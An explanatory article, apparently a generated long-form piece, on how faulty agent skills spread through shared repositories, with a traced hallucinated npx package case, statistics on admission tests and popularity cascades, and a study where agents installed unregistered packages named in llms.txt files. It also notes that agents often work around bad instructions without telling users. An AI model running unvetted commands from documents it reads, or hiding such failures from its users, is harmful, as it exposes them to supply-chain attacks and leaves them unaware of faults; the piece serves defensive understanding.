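# How faulty agent skills spread through shared repositories

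## What agent skills are and how they come to be shared

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and documents, that an AI agent loads when a task requires it. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task largely by itself, reading files, running commands and using other software. A skill gives the agent knowledge that its model lacks or would have to work out again each time, such as how a company lays out its sales reports or how to fill in a PDF form. The AI company Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and within a year a few dozen products supported it, many of them from Anthropic's competitors.

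Skills are mostly plain text, so people and agents can copy them as easily as any other file. This is much of their appeal, but it also lets a mistake reach many users who had no part in writing the skill and may not know enough to notice it. Their agents follow the faulty instructions anyway.

### Inside the folder

Every skill must contain a file named SKILL.md, which opens with a short header giving the skill's name and description, followed by the instructions (the body). The skill's folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. Agent Skills, the format's website, divides loading into three stages. At startup, the agent loads only the name and description of each available skill (discovery). When a task matches a description, the agent reads all of SKILL.md (activation). It then follows the instructions, opening other files or running scripts as needed (execution).

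The staging saves space, because a model can hold only a limited amount of text in view at once. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Agent Skills*, a name and description take up about 100 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) and the body takes up under 5,000. Files that the agent never opens take up no space, and a script adds only its output, since the agent runs the code without reading it. The agent therefore picks a skill based on its description, before reading the procedure, and it can miss an error inside a script unless the error shows in the output.

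Here is an invented skill with one wrong command:

```
---
name: back-up-database
description: Saves a full copy of a PostgreSQL database.
  Use before any change to its tables.
---
1. Run: pg_dump --schema-only DATABASE > backup.sql
   (put the name of the database in place of DATABASE)
2. Check that backup.sql exists and is not empty.
3. Tell the user that the backup is complete.
```

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete some unused columns from a customer table. The request matches the skill's description, which the agent has had in context since startup, so the agent opens SKILL.md and runs the first command. The option `--schema-only` makes the backup program save the table definitions but none of the rows. The resulting file is still many lines long, so step 2 succeeds, and the agent reports a complete backup and deletes the columns. A week later the user discovers that one of the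 columns was in use and restores the backup. The restore, like every earlier step, produces no error message, but the restored tables are empty.

This is a *faulty skill*, meaning that an agent that follows it as written fails, or does worse than it would without the skill, in a setting for which the author offers it. Many libraries have an *admission test*, which is any check that a skill must pass before it is added. The backup skill would pass quite a few of these tests. A *static check*, which inspects the files without running the skill on a task, would find a valid name, a clear description and no missing files. Even a test that ran the skill and looked for backup.sql would pass it. To catch the mistake, a tester would have to restore the backup and look for the rows. A faulty skill that has passed the check meant to keep such skills out is a *false-positive skill*.

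### How agents came to write skills

Agents were storing their own procedures well before the SKILL.md format existed. The best-known early example is Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a program built on OpenAI's model GPT-4 that played the building game Minecraft. Voyager set itself a task, such as making a stone shovel, and GPT-4 wrote code to carry it out. The system ran the code in the game and passed any error messages and reports of what had happened back to GPT-4 for another attempt. After each round, a second instance of GPT-4 used the task and the state of the game to judge whether the code had succeeded. If it had, Voyager saved the code in a skill library, indexed by its description. After four failed rounds, Voyager moved on to another task.

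Voyager thus admitted a skill to its library based on one model's judgment of a single run. GPT-4 had instructions to write general, reusable functions, but the test did not require the code to work a second time or from a different starting position. Later programs could also call earlier ones, so a flaw in a stored function could affect any program that used it.

On the whole, the library helped. Wang and colleagues tested it in a new game world on four new tasks, with three attempts at each. Voyager completed all twelve attempts with the library and eleven without it, and it needed fewer rounds with the library. They also gave the library to a different agent, AutoGPT, which completed four of the twelve attempts with it and none without it. The first prominent library of machine-written skills was therefore also an early case of one agent benefiting from skills another agent had written.

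Research on the subject has since grown quickly. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of skill libraries that change over time, covers 124 papers through May 2026. Two date from 2023, and 103 from the first five months of 2026. Not all of these papers concern SKILL.md folders. Li found the word "skill" used for six different things, including program code, written lessons and small additions to a model's parameters.

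A *model-written skill* is one that a language model produces, either from records of its own tasks or from a prompt. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a deliberately simple version of the first method. A model attempts a set of practice tasks, and the system records each attempt, including failures. An extractor, which may be the same model, reads each record separately and notes patterns that led to success or failure. It then merges these notes in groups, removing duplicates and reconciling overlaps, and repeats the merging until a single set remains. From that set it writes a skill in the Agent Skills format. Someone reading the finished skill cannot tell whether a general rule in it is based on twenty attempts or one.

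Huang and colleagues applied no filter for quality along the way. They measured the result afterwards, on tasks that the model had not practiced:

Δ = score with the skill − score without it

The second term is the *no-skill baseline*, the score of the same agent on the same tasks with no skill loaded. When Δ is below zero, the skill has caused *negative transfer*. For example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 51.99 on a set of simulated household tasks with no skill. It scored 2.49 points lower with a skill that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had distilled from Flash-Lite's records. The drop is small, but no one could have detected it without the baseline.

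Ordinary users can get a model-written skill through a much simpler process. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) advises people working on a task with Claude, the company's model, to ask it to turn its successful approaches and common mistakes into a skill. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Skills*, describes a skill for making skills. Claude asks how the user works, then creates the folder and formats SKILL.md. Neither method requires anyone to try the new skill on a second task, though *Equipping agents* recommends first evaluating where the agent struggles.

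### A common format

Sources disagree about when the format became an open standard. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) dates the standard to October 2025, the month Anthropic launched skills in its own products. A note at the top of Anthropic's engineering article dates the standard to December 18, 2025, and the programmer Simon Willison remarked on it the next day. December is therefore the better date for the standard, and October for the format.

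Agent Skills' *Client Showcase* now lists 33 products that read the format, including Anthropic's Claude and Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, VS Code and Cursor. Most are tools for programmers. Following the standard lets all of these products load a skill, but doesn't guarantee that the skill works in any of them. The header must contain only a name and a description, so an author need not record which model the skill was written for or whether anyone has tested it. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, liked how short the specification was but also called it "quite heavily under-specified".

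### How a skill reaches other people

Many skills travel through a *registry*, a public site or index where people find and install them. Vercel's *Introducing skills, the open agent skills ecosystem* presented an installer that fetches a skill with one typed command, and a directory named skills.sh. According to Vercel's *About skills.sh*, the directory lists every public skill distributed through the installer and ranks them by number of installs. It shows that number beside each skill, along with the results of security audits. Counts of installs, downloads or the stars that users award on the code-hosting site GitHub are *popularity signals*. They show that people fetched or liked a skill, but not what happened when their agents used it.

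Skills can also be shared by copying, which is older and needs no registry. A user can put a skill's folder into a project, where everyone who works on the project receives it with the rest of the files, or can fork the skill's public repository, which means starting a separate version of it. *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* (2026), from George Washington University's open-source office (GW OSPO), describes an example. A teacher at the university used several AI tools to distill thirty video lectures on scientific writing into a skill, which now has more than a hundred forks. One fork, by Duncan Brown of Syracuse University, adds advice for physicists and a file recording what changed and why. The published version of a skill is the *source*, and the version a user has placed in their own project is the *copy*. If the author corrects the source, an ordinary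 copy stays as it was until someone updates it.

Companies also distribute skills internally, and Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization* describes several ways to do it. An owner of the company's account can upload a skill, which immediately becomes available to everyone and is on by default. Employees can share skills with named colleagues, who must switch them on. Employees can also publish skills to the organization's library, where an owner may have to approve them first, depending on the account's settings. Team plans usually start with the "Open" setting, which allows skills into the library without review. Anthropic advises owners to test a skill on their own account before distributing it, but they can upload it without doing so.

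A *shared library* is a set of skills that several agents or users draw on and that changes for all of them at once. Its skills are synchronized rather than copied. When the owner of a shared skill saves a new version, Anthropic's system delivers it to every recipient the next time they use the skill. Programs that call Claude through its programming interface can also receive changes this way. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, a guide for administrators, warns that a program that does not specify a version gets the latest one, so an upload by anyone in the workspace immediately changes what working agents do. Synchronization prevents outdated copies, but it spreads new mistakes as fast as corrections. Some research systems, such as SkillClaw, also let software revise the shared skills based on many users' sessions.

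### How many there are

The latest figure, from GW OSPO in August 2026, is about 1.9 million public skills in community directories. Three months earlier, *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) listed more than 700,000 on the registry SkillsMP, 300,000 on SkillNet, 90,000 on skills.sh, 80,000 on SkillHub and 40,000 on ClawHub. These counts shouldn't be added together, because the same skill can appear on several sites.

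The directories behind the 1.9 million collected their files from GitHub automatically, so a large count doesn't mean that authors submitted that many finished skills. In December 2025, Liu and colleagues gathered 42,447 entries from two marketplaces, SkillsMP and skills.rest. They removed 7,353 that pointed to repositories that no longer existed, along with duplicates, texts in languages other than English, and entries with fewer than ten lines of instructions, most of which were placeholders. That left 31,132. The number of scripts fell far more, from 54,980 to 3,574. The largest single reason was that the same script appeared in more than one skill, so copying was evidently common within two months of the format's launch.

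### Four ways to be faulty

The backup skill was wrong from the start, because its command could not have saved the data with any database or model. GW OSPO describes a less obvious version of the same fault. Its author and students read skills from public engineering repositories and found many that were tidy and confident but gave procedures a practitioner would question. These skills had apparently never been tested on a real problem by someone able to recognize an error.

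Other skills are right only in the author's setting. Brown also wrote a skill that draws up research budgets using Syracuse University's overhead agreement and staff benefit rates. At another university, it would produce a budget that looks tidy but is wrong. Technical settings differ too. According to Anthropic's documentation, a skill has full network access in Claude Code, but when it runs through the API it has no network access and cannot install extra software. A skill that begins by downloading a package would therefore work in Claude Code but fail through the API.

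The budget skill can become faulty at Syracuse too, because it contains a federal salary cap and other rules that change. When one does, the skill will keep filling in spreadsheets by the old rules without any sign of trouble. Skills that depend on a particular version of a program become outdated in the same way.

The last kind of fault is a mismatch between the skill and the model that reads it. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Transfer*, report that a skill that greatly improves a strong model's results may do little for a weak model, and sometimes makes its results worse than with no skill. They hypothesize that the strong model silently fills in steps that the text leaves out. If so, an author who tests only with a strong model is unlikely to notice the gaps. The effect could also hide an outright error, since a capable enough model might notice the mistaken `--schema-only`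 in the backup skill and omit it.

A careful author can find the first kind of fault on their own machine, given a good enough test. The other three may not appear there, and may show up only when somebody tries the skill in another setting, at a later date or with another model. Passing a single admission test on the author's machine is therefore weak evidence that a skill is free of these three faults.

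None of the four requires bad intent. Liu and colleagues, who study security, distinguish malicious developers and attackers who take over somebody else's skill from developers who are merely negligent, but they concede that their scanner cannot reliably tell deliberate harm from carelessness. The difference may not matter much to the user of a faulty skill, but sabotage and mistakes require different defenses. In its documentation, Anthropic tells users to take skills only from trusted sources, meaning Anthropic and the users themselves. This is sensible advice against sabotage, but it does little against honest mistakes, which people also make in their own skills. The automatic scan that Anthropic offers to large organizations looks for hidden code, data sent to outsiders and attempts to tamper with Claude's safeguards. The backup skill does none of these things. In a separate part of its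 guide for administrators, Anthropic warns that poor instructions can make an agent perform worse, and recommends that every skill come with three to five test requests, run on each model the organization uses. The scan, where it is on, automatically blocks skills that fail it, but the performance tests happen only if the organization makes somebody run them.

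## Traced cases of a mistake that spread

The backup skill is made up, but a real skill with a wrong command had reached 237 public repositories by January 2026. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Charlie Eriksen traced the command back to the day it first appeared. Eriksen works for Aikido, which sells security software to programmers.

### A package that did not exist

On October 17, 2025, a commit (a saved set of changes) added 47 skills to wshobson/agents, a public GitHub repository of extensions for Claude Code. Eriksen says a model wrote the skills and saw no sign that a person had reviewed them. The owner presented the skills as part of a "production-ready" system on the repository's front page that month, a copy of which is in ecosyste.ms' *Claude Code Plugins*.

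At least two of the skills, react-modernization and dependency-upgrade, contained the faulty command, which began with `npx react-codeshift`. It was meant to run codemods for React, a popular JavaScript library for building web pages. Codemods are small programs that programmers can use to update old code automatically when a library changes. The tool npx runs a JavaScript package, first downloading it from the public registry npm if the computer doesn't have it. But npm had never contained a package called react-codeshift.

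Two real packages have similar names. Facebook's jscodeshift runs codemods of any kind, and the React team's react-codemod is a collection made for React. Eriksen's explanation is that the model blended the two names, and the text of the skill fits this. An old copy, SkillsCat's *react-modernization*, has these two commands almost next to each other:

```
npm install -g jscodeshift
npx react-codeshift <transform> <path>
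```

The first command installs the real tool, and the second calls one that doesn't exist. A programmer who knew the tools could have noticed the mismatch by reading the commands. Anyone else could have found it by running the second command once, since npx stops with an error when npm has no package of that name. This mistake is much easier to catch than the one in the backup skill. Voyager ran every program before saving it, so it would have rejected this one at the first attempt.

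Agents that followed the skill before January 2026 would have hit that error. A capable agent would probably have looked for the right tool and carried on, so the job would have taken slightly longer and the user would have had no problem to report.

### How the command spread

In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen recalls following a database tool's documentation in July 2025 and finding that it named a package nobody had registered. Eriksen, who was not looking for faulty skills, then began to search for other commands that named unregistered packages. In December, Eriksen extended the search to GitHub and found react-codeshift in more than 200 repositories. By January 14, 2026, the number had reached 237.

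According to Eriksen, all 237 trace back to the October commit. About 100 are forks that keep the react-modernization skill in the same folder. One user copied it into more than 30 of their own repositories. A few people moved it to different folders, and somebody translated it into Japanese. Somebody else replaced npx with bunx, another program that runs packages from the same registry, but kept the made-up name.

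The shared name alone would not prove copying, because models can invent the same name independently. Yuan (2026) found this in *Skills That Don't Exist* with skill names, which agents also make up and repeat. The identical file paths are much better evidence. For the repositories without matching paths, Eriksen gives the conclusion but not the individual histories.

The additional copies were not evidence that the command worked, because none of these ways of copying involves running it. Forking a repository takes one click, moving a file changes only its location, and a translator leaves the command unchanged because it is the same in every language. The person who switched to bunx edited the faulty line, but could do so without knowing whether the package existed. Even regular use of the skill might not test the line, because an agent would reach it only during a React upgrade, and only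 if it decided to use a codemod.

The number of repositories is also a poor measure of the number of users. One person accounts for more than 30 of them, and people often fork a repository without using its contents.

### Downloads of an empty package

On January 14 Eriksen registered react-codeshift on npm as an empty package, before an attacker could take the name. It got about 74 downloads on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3. By Eriksen's account, a new package that nobody wants typically gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from security scanners and sites that mirror the registry, and none after that. Eriksen concluded that the later downloads came from agents following the skills.

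This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The counts don't show who downloaded the package. A programmer may have typed the command after reading it in the skill, or another researcher may have been checking the name. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen treats packages with fewer than about 100 total downloads as probably all noise, and react-codeshift had about 86 after six days. Only the timing of its last twelve downloads distinguishes it from those packages. Even if agents made all twelve, that is only two or three a day.

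Ordinary documentation and scripts had already sent far more traffic to missing packages. After Aikido registered the unclaimed name openapi-generator-cli, a shortened form of a real package's name, the package was downloaded 48,356 times. Aikido has a commercial reason to stress such dangers, and Eriksen's articles promote its products. But Eriksen also reports that react-codeshift harmed nobody and that no major repository was affected.

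A study of llms.txt files, which websites use to offer documentation to AI models, provided better evidence in August 2026 that agents run such commands. Le Fil IA's *Claude, Codex et Hermes installent du code non identifié dans des réseaux* (2026), a summary of reporting by Ars Technica, describes how researchers at an Israeli startup examined 8,265 of these files and found 120 that pointed to packages or web domains nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of the names and published packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them. Within an hour they had a connection from a Fortune 500 company, and several dozen other organizations followed. The logs recorded Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, among the programs that had started the installations. The files were not skills, but the study makes Eriksen's reading of the twelve downloads more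 credible.

### The correction and the copies it missed

The source no longer contains the command. The security company Snyk audited the source on March 7, 2026, and its findings, in skills.sh's *react-modernization* (2026), describe commands that call the real jscodeshift. A copy that Snyk audited for skills.sh on February 16 already had the new commands, so the source was probably corrected by mid-February, within four months of the original commit.

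Changing the package name alone may not have fixed the old commands, which also named a file to run, new-jsx-transform.js. The replacement commands in Tessl's *react-modernization* don't name that file, but they do name update-react-imports.js. The person who made the correction apparently had to check what the real collection contained, which the model had not done.

The correction has reached only some of the copies. Tessl lists a corrected one, in another project's test folder, that calls jscodeshift. The copy on SkillsCat, which belongs to a repository named libreuiux-claude-code, still had the made-up command eight months after its last update, and users could install that copy with one typed command. The skills.sh directory has also listed it, so the directory has offered both the corrected source and an uncorrected copy under the same name. No one seems to have published a count of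 how many of the 237 repositories still have the line.

Checking whether the package exists would no longer catch this mistake, because Eriksen has registered react-codeshift, although the package does nothing. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four other names that researchers had given as examples of packages invented by models, and found that all four also existed on PyPI, the main registry for Python. One was tabula, which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. The package with that name formats text tables and was last released in 2012, and the programmer actually needs tabula-py. A useful test has to check that the package does the job described in the skill.

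Eriksen's remark that no popular project was affected is more accurate for the copies than for the source. The skills.sh page for *react-modernization* lists 8,800 installs of the skill and 36,800 GitHub stars for the whole source repository. The directory first recorded the skill on January 20, six days after Eriksen registered the package, and some of the installs may predate the correction.

The same repository had a second, more widespread fault: its skills directed agents to reference documents, templates, examples and scripts that had never existed. On March 7, 2026, a commit by Hobson (2026) removed these references from 115 skills. According to the commit message, they had confused people who installed the skills. The old copy of react-modernization on SkillsCat lists seven such files, including a script for applying codemods. The repository had only 47 skills in October, so at least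 68 of the 115 were added later, and the mistake kept appearing in new skills for months. A static check for each listed file would have caught it.

### Skills that never load

Some skills fail because the agent never receives them. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, skips any skill that fails certain checks when an agent loads, then runs the agent without it and gives no warning. Gomez (2026) notes in *Copilot Studio* that Microsoft documents this behavior and lists eight reasons a skill may be skipped, including a missing name, a description that is too long, the wrong text encoding and a name that another skill already has.

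If an author writes "Checks expenses against policy: limits and receipts" as a skill's description without putting quotation marks around it, the colon makes the header invalid. Copilot Studio then skips the skill, even if its instructions are excellent. The agent performs as it would without the skill, while the user believes the skill is helping. This is not a faulty skill in the sense used here, because the agent never follows it.

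Gomez also describes a fault that cuts off part of a skill's description. In the header, a space followed by # starts a comment, so if a description mentions "example #4521", the software discards everything from the # onward. The header is still valid, so the skill can load, but the agent has only part of the description when deciding whether to use the skill.

These faults began to matter to more people in October 2026, when Microsoft's documentation added a marketplace, still in preview, where colleagues can share skills. Each recipient's agent gets a snapshot of the skill. If the author corrects the skill, the recipient sees a notification, but the agent keeps the old version until the recipient accepts the new one. Two teams may also unknowingly give different skills the same name. The documentation does not cover how the marketplace handles this, but Copilot Studio usually skips one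 of the two. Gomez reports no count of skills lost in any of these ways.

An author can catch most of these problems before sharing a skill. Gomez wrote a program to do this, and reports that six of Microsoft's eight reasons can be checked from the files alone. But format checks would not have caught react-codeshift, which was in a well-formed skill. Rulestack's *Our CLAUDE.md and skills named 190 commands* describes a smaller case that format checks also missed. A software project's instructions for agents, including nine skills, named 190 commands. One of these pointed to a deleted script for 24 days while all 28 of the project's format tests passed.

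### From single cases to a rate

The react-codeshift case shows that a wrong instruction can spread from one repository to hundreds, mainly through forks, without anyone checking it, but not how often this happens. Eriksen found the mistake by comparing commands with a list of registered packages. That method would not catch the backup skill, whose command is real, or a budget skill with an old salary cap. Eriksen also reports no tests of the other skills in the October commit, so even the share of faulty skills in that commit is unknown. People trace a mistake only if they have a reason to look for it, and users rarely do when their agents work around a bad command without telling them.

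## Why acceptance and popularity can mislead: the theory

Traced cases can't give a rate, but simple arithmetic shows what the share of faulty skills in a library depends on and how long a fault can go unnoticed. Four small models cover, in order, admitting a skill, updating it, waiting for complaints and following earlier users. Their inputs are illustrative, not measured.

### What an admission test lets through

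Suppose that a library receives 1,000 candidate skills, 30% of them faulty. Its admission test passes 20% of the faulty skills and 90% of the sound ones. So 60 of the 300 faulty candidates get in, along with 630 of the 700 sound ones. The library now holds 690 skills, and 60 of them, or 8.7%, are false-positive skills. If π is the faulty share of the candidates, a the rate at which the test passes faulty skills, and b the rate at which it passes sound ones, then

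faulty share of admitted skills = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

The test helps a lot, since without it 30% of the library's skills would be faulty. But if 70% of the candidates were faulty, the same test would produce a much worse library, with 34% of its skills faulty. We therefore can't judge how reliable an accepted skill is without some idea of how many of the skills people or models submitted were faulty.

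The number of rejections doesn't show how well a test works either. A test that passed 69% of candidates at random would also admit 690 skills, but 207 of them would be faulty. A test's value depends on how much more often it passes sound skills than faulty ones. A static check might pass 90% of both, because a wrong command like the one in the backup skill doesn't affect the format. Such a check would reject 100 candidates and leave the faulty share at 30%.

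A second test helps only if it catches faults that the first misses. If it had the same pass rates and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, it would let through 12 of the 60 remaining faulty skills, and the faulty share would fall to about 2%. But if both tests check for a non-empty backup.sql, the backup skill will pass both.

Allowing repeated attempts at the same test lets in more faulty skills, because a verdict can depend partly on luck, especially when a language model gives it. If authors may resubmit a rejected skill unchanged up to twice, and each verdict is independent of the earlier ones, 49% of the faulty candidates eventually get in and make up 17% of the library.

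A library's ordinary records contain only passes and rejections, which are not enough to estimate *a*. Somebody has to either put skills with known faults through the test or retest a sample of the admitted skills more strictly.

### Comparing two versions by their scores

Skills also change after admission. Systems that let a model revise a skill usually try the old and new versions on some tasks and keep the new one if it scores higher. SkillClaw, for example, runs these comparisons every night.

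Suppose the current version succeeds on 50% of tasks and a proposed update would lower this to 45%. A tester gives each version 20 fresh runs and accepts the update only if it has more successes. On average the update will have one success fewer, but chance typically shifts the difference by about three successes in either direction, so the tester accepts the worse version about 32% of the time.

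The tester can use more runs or require a bigger lead. The table also shows what happens to a good update that would raise the success rate from 50% to 60%.

| Runs of each version | Lead required (successes) | Bad update accepted | Good update accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 32% | 68% |
| 20 | 5 | 4% | 21% |
| 100 | 1 | 22% | 91% |
| 100 | 5 | 9% | 78% |
| 500 | 1 | 5% | over 99% |

With 20 runs, requiring a lead of five rejects nearly all the bad updates and four-fifths of the good ones. Only more runs improve both figures, but 500 runs of each version is a lot when a single run may take an agent an hour.

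Repeated tries increase the chance that a worse version wins a comparison. If a model proposes five updates, each five points worse than the current version, the chance that at least one wins its 20-run comparison is 85%. With ten updates, it is 98%. Picking the best of several candidates also inflates the winner's score, an effect statisticians call the Optimizer's Curse. Among eight versions that all succeed half the time, the highest scorer will average about 13 successes out of 20, so it will appear to succeed 66% of the time.

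*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured the effect in agents that ran on small models, answered school mathematics and science questions, and revised their own prompts. The agents kept any change that raised their score on a fixed set of 40 problems, and ZayxShawn then checked each accepted change on 120 others. In runs where no large improvement was available, the agents accepted 13 to 21 changes, and 72% to 100% of these brought no gain on the other problems. The weakest agent ended 4.9 points worse than it started.

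ZayxShawn's remedy works like a bet. The old and new versions attempt the same problems, and the test counts only the problems that exactly one of them solves. The new version starts with a stake of 1, which grows by half when it wins and shrinks by half when it loses. The agent accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. A version that is no better than the old one has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the test runs. This limit applies to each proposal separately, so a hundred worthless proposals could still produce about five acceptances.

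The stricter rule accepted almost no useless changes, but in one experiment with a moderate improvement available, it gained 14 points while the simple rule gained 18. The simple rule also accepted some harmful changes in that experiment.

A skill's average score can also rise while the skill gets worse at some tasks. An update that fixes six tasks and breaks five raises the total score by one, so the simple rule accepts it, even though it harms users who depend on the five broken tasks. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured such losses in skill documents that a model had revised under the simple rule. Accepted updates broke between 2.5% and 42.8% of the tasks that the previous version had solved, depending on the benchmark and the model. Some of these losses are probably due to chance, because an agent can fail a task it solved before even when the skill hasn't changed.

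Their alternative counts wins and losses task by task. Five wins and three losses is weak evidence that the new version is better, because a result at least that favorable would occur 36% of the time if the two versions were equally good. Eight wins and no losses would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time. A rule based on this count, which also limits how many solved tasks an update may break, produced the highest-scoring final skills in all 20 combinations of benchmark and model, even though it rejected more updates.

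Reusing the same test tasks also makes the updates gradually adapt to those tasks, because each proposal draws on the results of earlier ones. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, addressed this by giving the model that proposes changes a pass or fail result for each change, but no scores. They also required stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grew. In 200-round searches for better machine-learning programs, up to 20.7% of the changes that other methods accepted were not real improvements, compared with none of those their method accepted.

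Such certainty takes a lot of data. Suppose two versions of a skill get different results on a fifth of all tasks, there is a single proposal, and the limit on errors is 5%. By their formula, 100 test tasks are enough to reliably detect only an improvement of about 14 points. Detecting an improvement of about 3 points takes 2,000 tasks, which is more than most skill authors have.

Current tools for improving skills use only some of these safeguards. *Prompt2Skill* (2026) describes a system that compares both versions of a skill on the same tasks and draws a new batch of tasks each round, but does not adjust for the number of candidates or rounds.

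### What silence is worth

A skill can fail many times before anyone reports it, so a maintainer who has heard no complaints may be wrong to conclude that it works. Let φ be the share of uses in which the skill fails, and q the chance that a failure leads to a report. Each use then produces a report with probability φq, so the first report takes 1/(φq) uses on average. If the skill fails in 5% of uses and users report 2% of the failures, the average is 1/(0.05 × 0.02) = 1,000 uses, about 50 of which will have failed. The chance that nobody has reported a failure after 1,000 uses is still 37%.

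By the same reasoning, a maintainer can infer little from a lack of reports. If a skill draws no reports in 1,000 uses, the maintainer can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of uses lead to a report. But if users report only 2% of failures, the skill could still be failing in as many as about 15% of uses. A skill that fails one time in ten has a 14% chance of drawing no reports in 1,000 uses.

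The failure rates that can be ruled out depend on q, the share of failures that users report. If users reported half of all failures, the same lack of reports would rule out any failure rate above 0.6%. If they reported one in 500, it would not rule out any failure rate at this level of confidence, because even a skill that failed every time would have a 14% chance of drawing no reports.

For skills, q is probably low. A capable agent often works around a bad instruction without telling its user. Some failures appear long after the skill has run, as with the backup that nobody needed for a week. A user who does notice a failure may blame the model, or may not know that the agent loaded a skill at all. Eriksen did not find the react-codeshift command through a user's complaint.

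Maintainers often don't know the number of uses either, because a count of installs doesn't show it.

### Following earlier users

People who can't judge a skill for themselves often look at how many others have adopted it. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this can lead a whole population to the wrong choice even when everyone reasons correctly.

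Applied to skills, their model assumes that a skill is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and that users decide one after another whether to adopt it. Each user first tries the skill privately, and the trial points to the right decision 70% of the time. Users can see what everyone before them decided, but not how those earlier trials went.

The first user follows the result of their own trial. The second user can infer that result from the first user's decision. If the second trial agrees with it, the second user makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out, and the second user tosses a coin.

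Now suppose the first two users have both adopted the skill, and the third user's trial goes badly. The first user's trial must have gone well, and the second user's probably did too. Together they outweigh one bad trial, so the third user adopts the skill anyway. The third user would also have adopted it after a good trial, so the fourth user learns nothing new from this decision. The fourth user is therefore in the same position as the third, as is everyone after them. This is an *informational cascade*, in which people are right to ignore their own information, and so later users can no longer learn anything from their choices.

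The chance of a wrong cascade is easy to calculate. Suppose the skill is faulty. The first user adopts it with probability 0.3. If so, the second user adopts it after a misleading trial (0.3), or after a correct trial and an unlucky coin toss (0.7 × ½), which comes to 0.65. Both therefore adopt it with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. By similar steps, both reject it with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree, and the third user starts afresh as though nobody had gone before. Eventually a cascade begins, and the probability that it is the wrong one is

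0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) ≈ 0.247

About a quarter of cascades thus settle on the wrong choice, so later users are right about 75% of the time, hardly better than the 70% they could manage alone. If 21 users had instead published their trial results, the majority result would have been right about 97% of the time.

In a cascade, ten thousand people may have adopted the skill, but their choices contain no more evidence than the first two trials. This makes cascades fragile. In the model, one public test result can be enough to make people pay attention to their own trials again, even if it is slightly less reliable than a single user's trial.

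A respected early user can make the crowd's choice less accurate. If others know that the first user's trials are slightly more reliable than their own, the second user copies the first user's choice, and so does everyone else. The whole population then depends on one trial and is right only about 70% of the time.

Install counts differ from the model because they show how many people adopted a skill but not how many looked at it and decided against it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys later work on this case. In one model, users see only the number of adoptions and don't know how many people came before them. With a large population, a cascade toward adoption is certain, whether the product is good or bad. If users have some idea of how many people came before them, a low count can also be evidence against a product, and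 cascades of rejection become possible. A skill's publication date might help users estimate that number.

The survey also cites a study of free software on the download site CNET, where downloads fell steeply with each step down the popularity ranking. The study attributes this pattern to cascades after comparing several other explanations. Of these cases, CNET is the most similar to a skill registry, although observing a real site that ranks its software can't show what people would have chosen without the ranking.

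*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports two experiments on a website where visitors could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to a version that gave no information about other people's choices. The rest went to one of eight separate "worlds," each of which showed how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. The first experiment had 7,149 participants and listed the songs in random order. The second had 7,192 participants, and the eight worlds sorted the songs by their own download counts.

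In both experiments, all eight worlds had a wider gap between popular and unpopular songs than the version without counts. Different songs also became popular in different worlds. "Lockdown," by the band 52metro, ranked 26th of 48 among people who chose independently, but it came first in one world and 40th in another. Sorting the songs by popularity increased both effects. Quality still mattered. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

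*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reversed the popularity figures partway through, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the best songs eventually recovered. A later reanalysis of the original data found that popularity matched quality more closely as downloads accumulated.

Music is an imperfect comparison, because a song has no equivalent of a wrong command. A user who installs a skill that plainly fails can drop it, however many installs it has. The experiment is more relevant to skills whose faults are hard to see, and to the choice of which skill to try first. Participants listened to fewer than four songs on average, so a typical participant never heard most of the songs. In a registry with thousands of skills, a user is even less likely to try any given one.

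Agents may follow a crowd more readily than people do. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the music experiment with 13 language models. Each agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. When agents could see earlier recommendations, their choices shifted from those the same model made independently. On average, this shift was about nine times as large as among people when the list was in random order, and four times as large when popular songs came first. Cascades among agents also self-corrected less well than those among people.

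The comparison with people is rough, because the human participants heard different songs and made a different kind of choice. More capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level with the sorted list. Today's leading models may follow it even less. But a registry that ranks skills by installs puts popular options first, and in this experiment that ordering made herding worse for 12 of the 13 models.

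### Why copies are not independent tests

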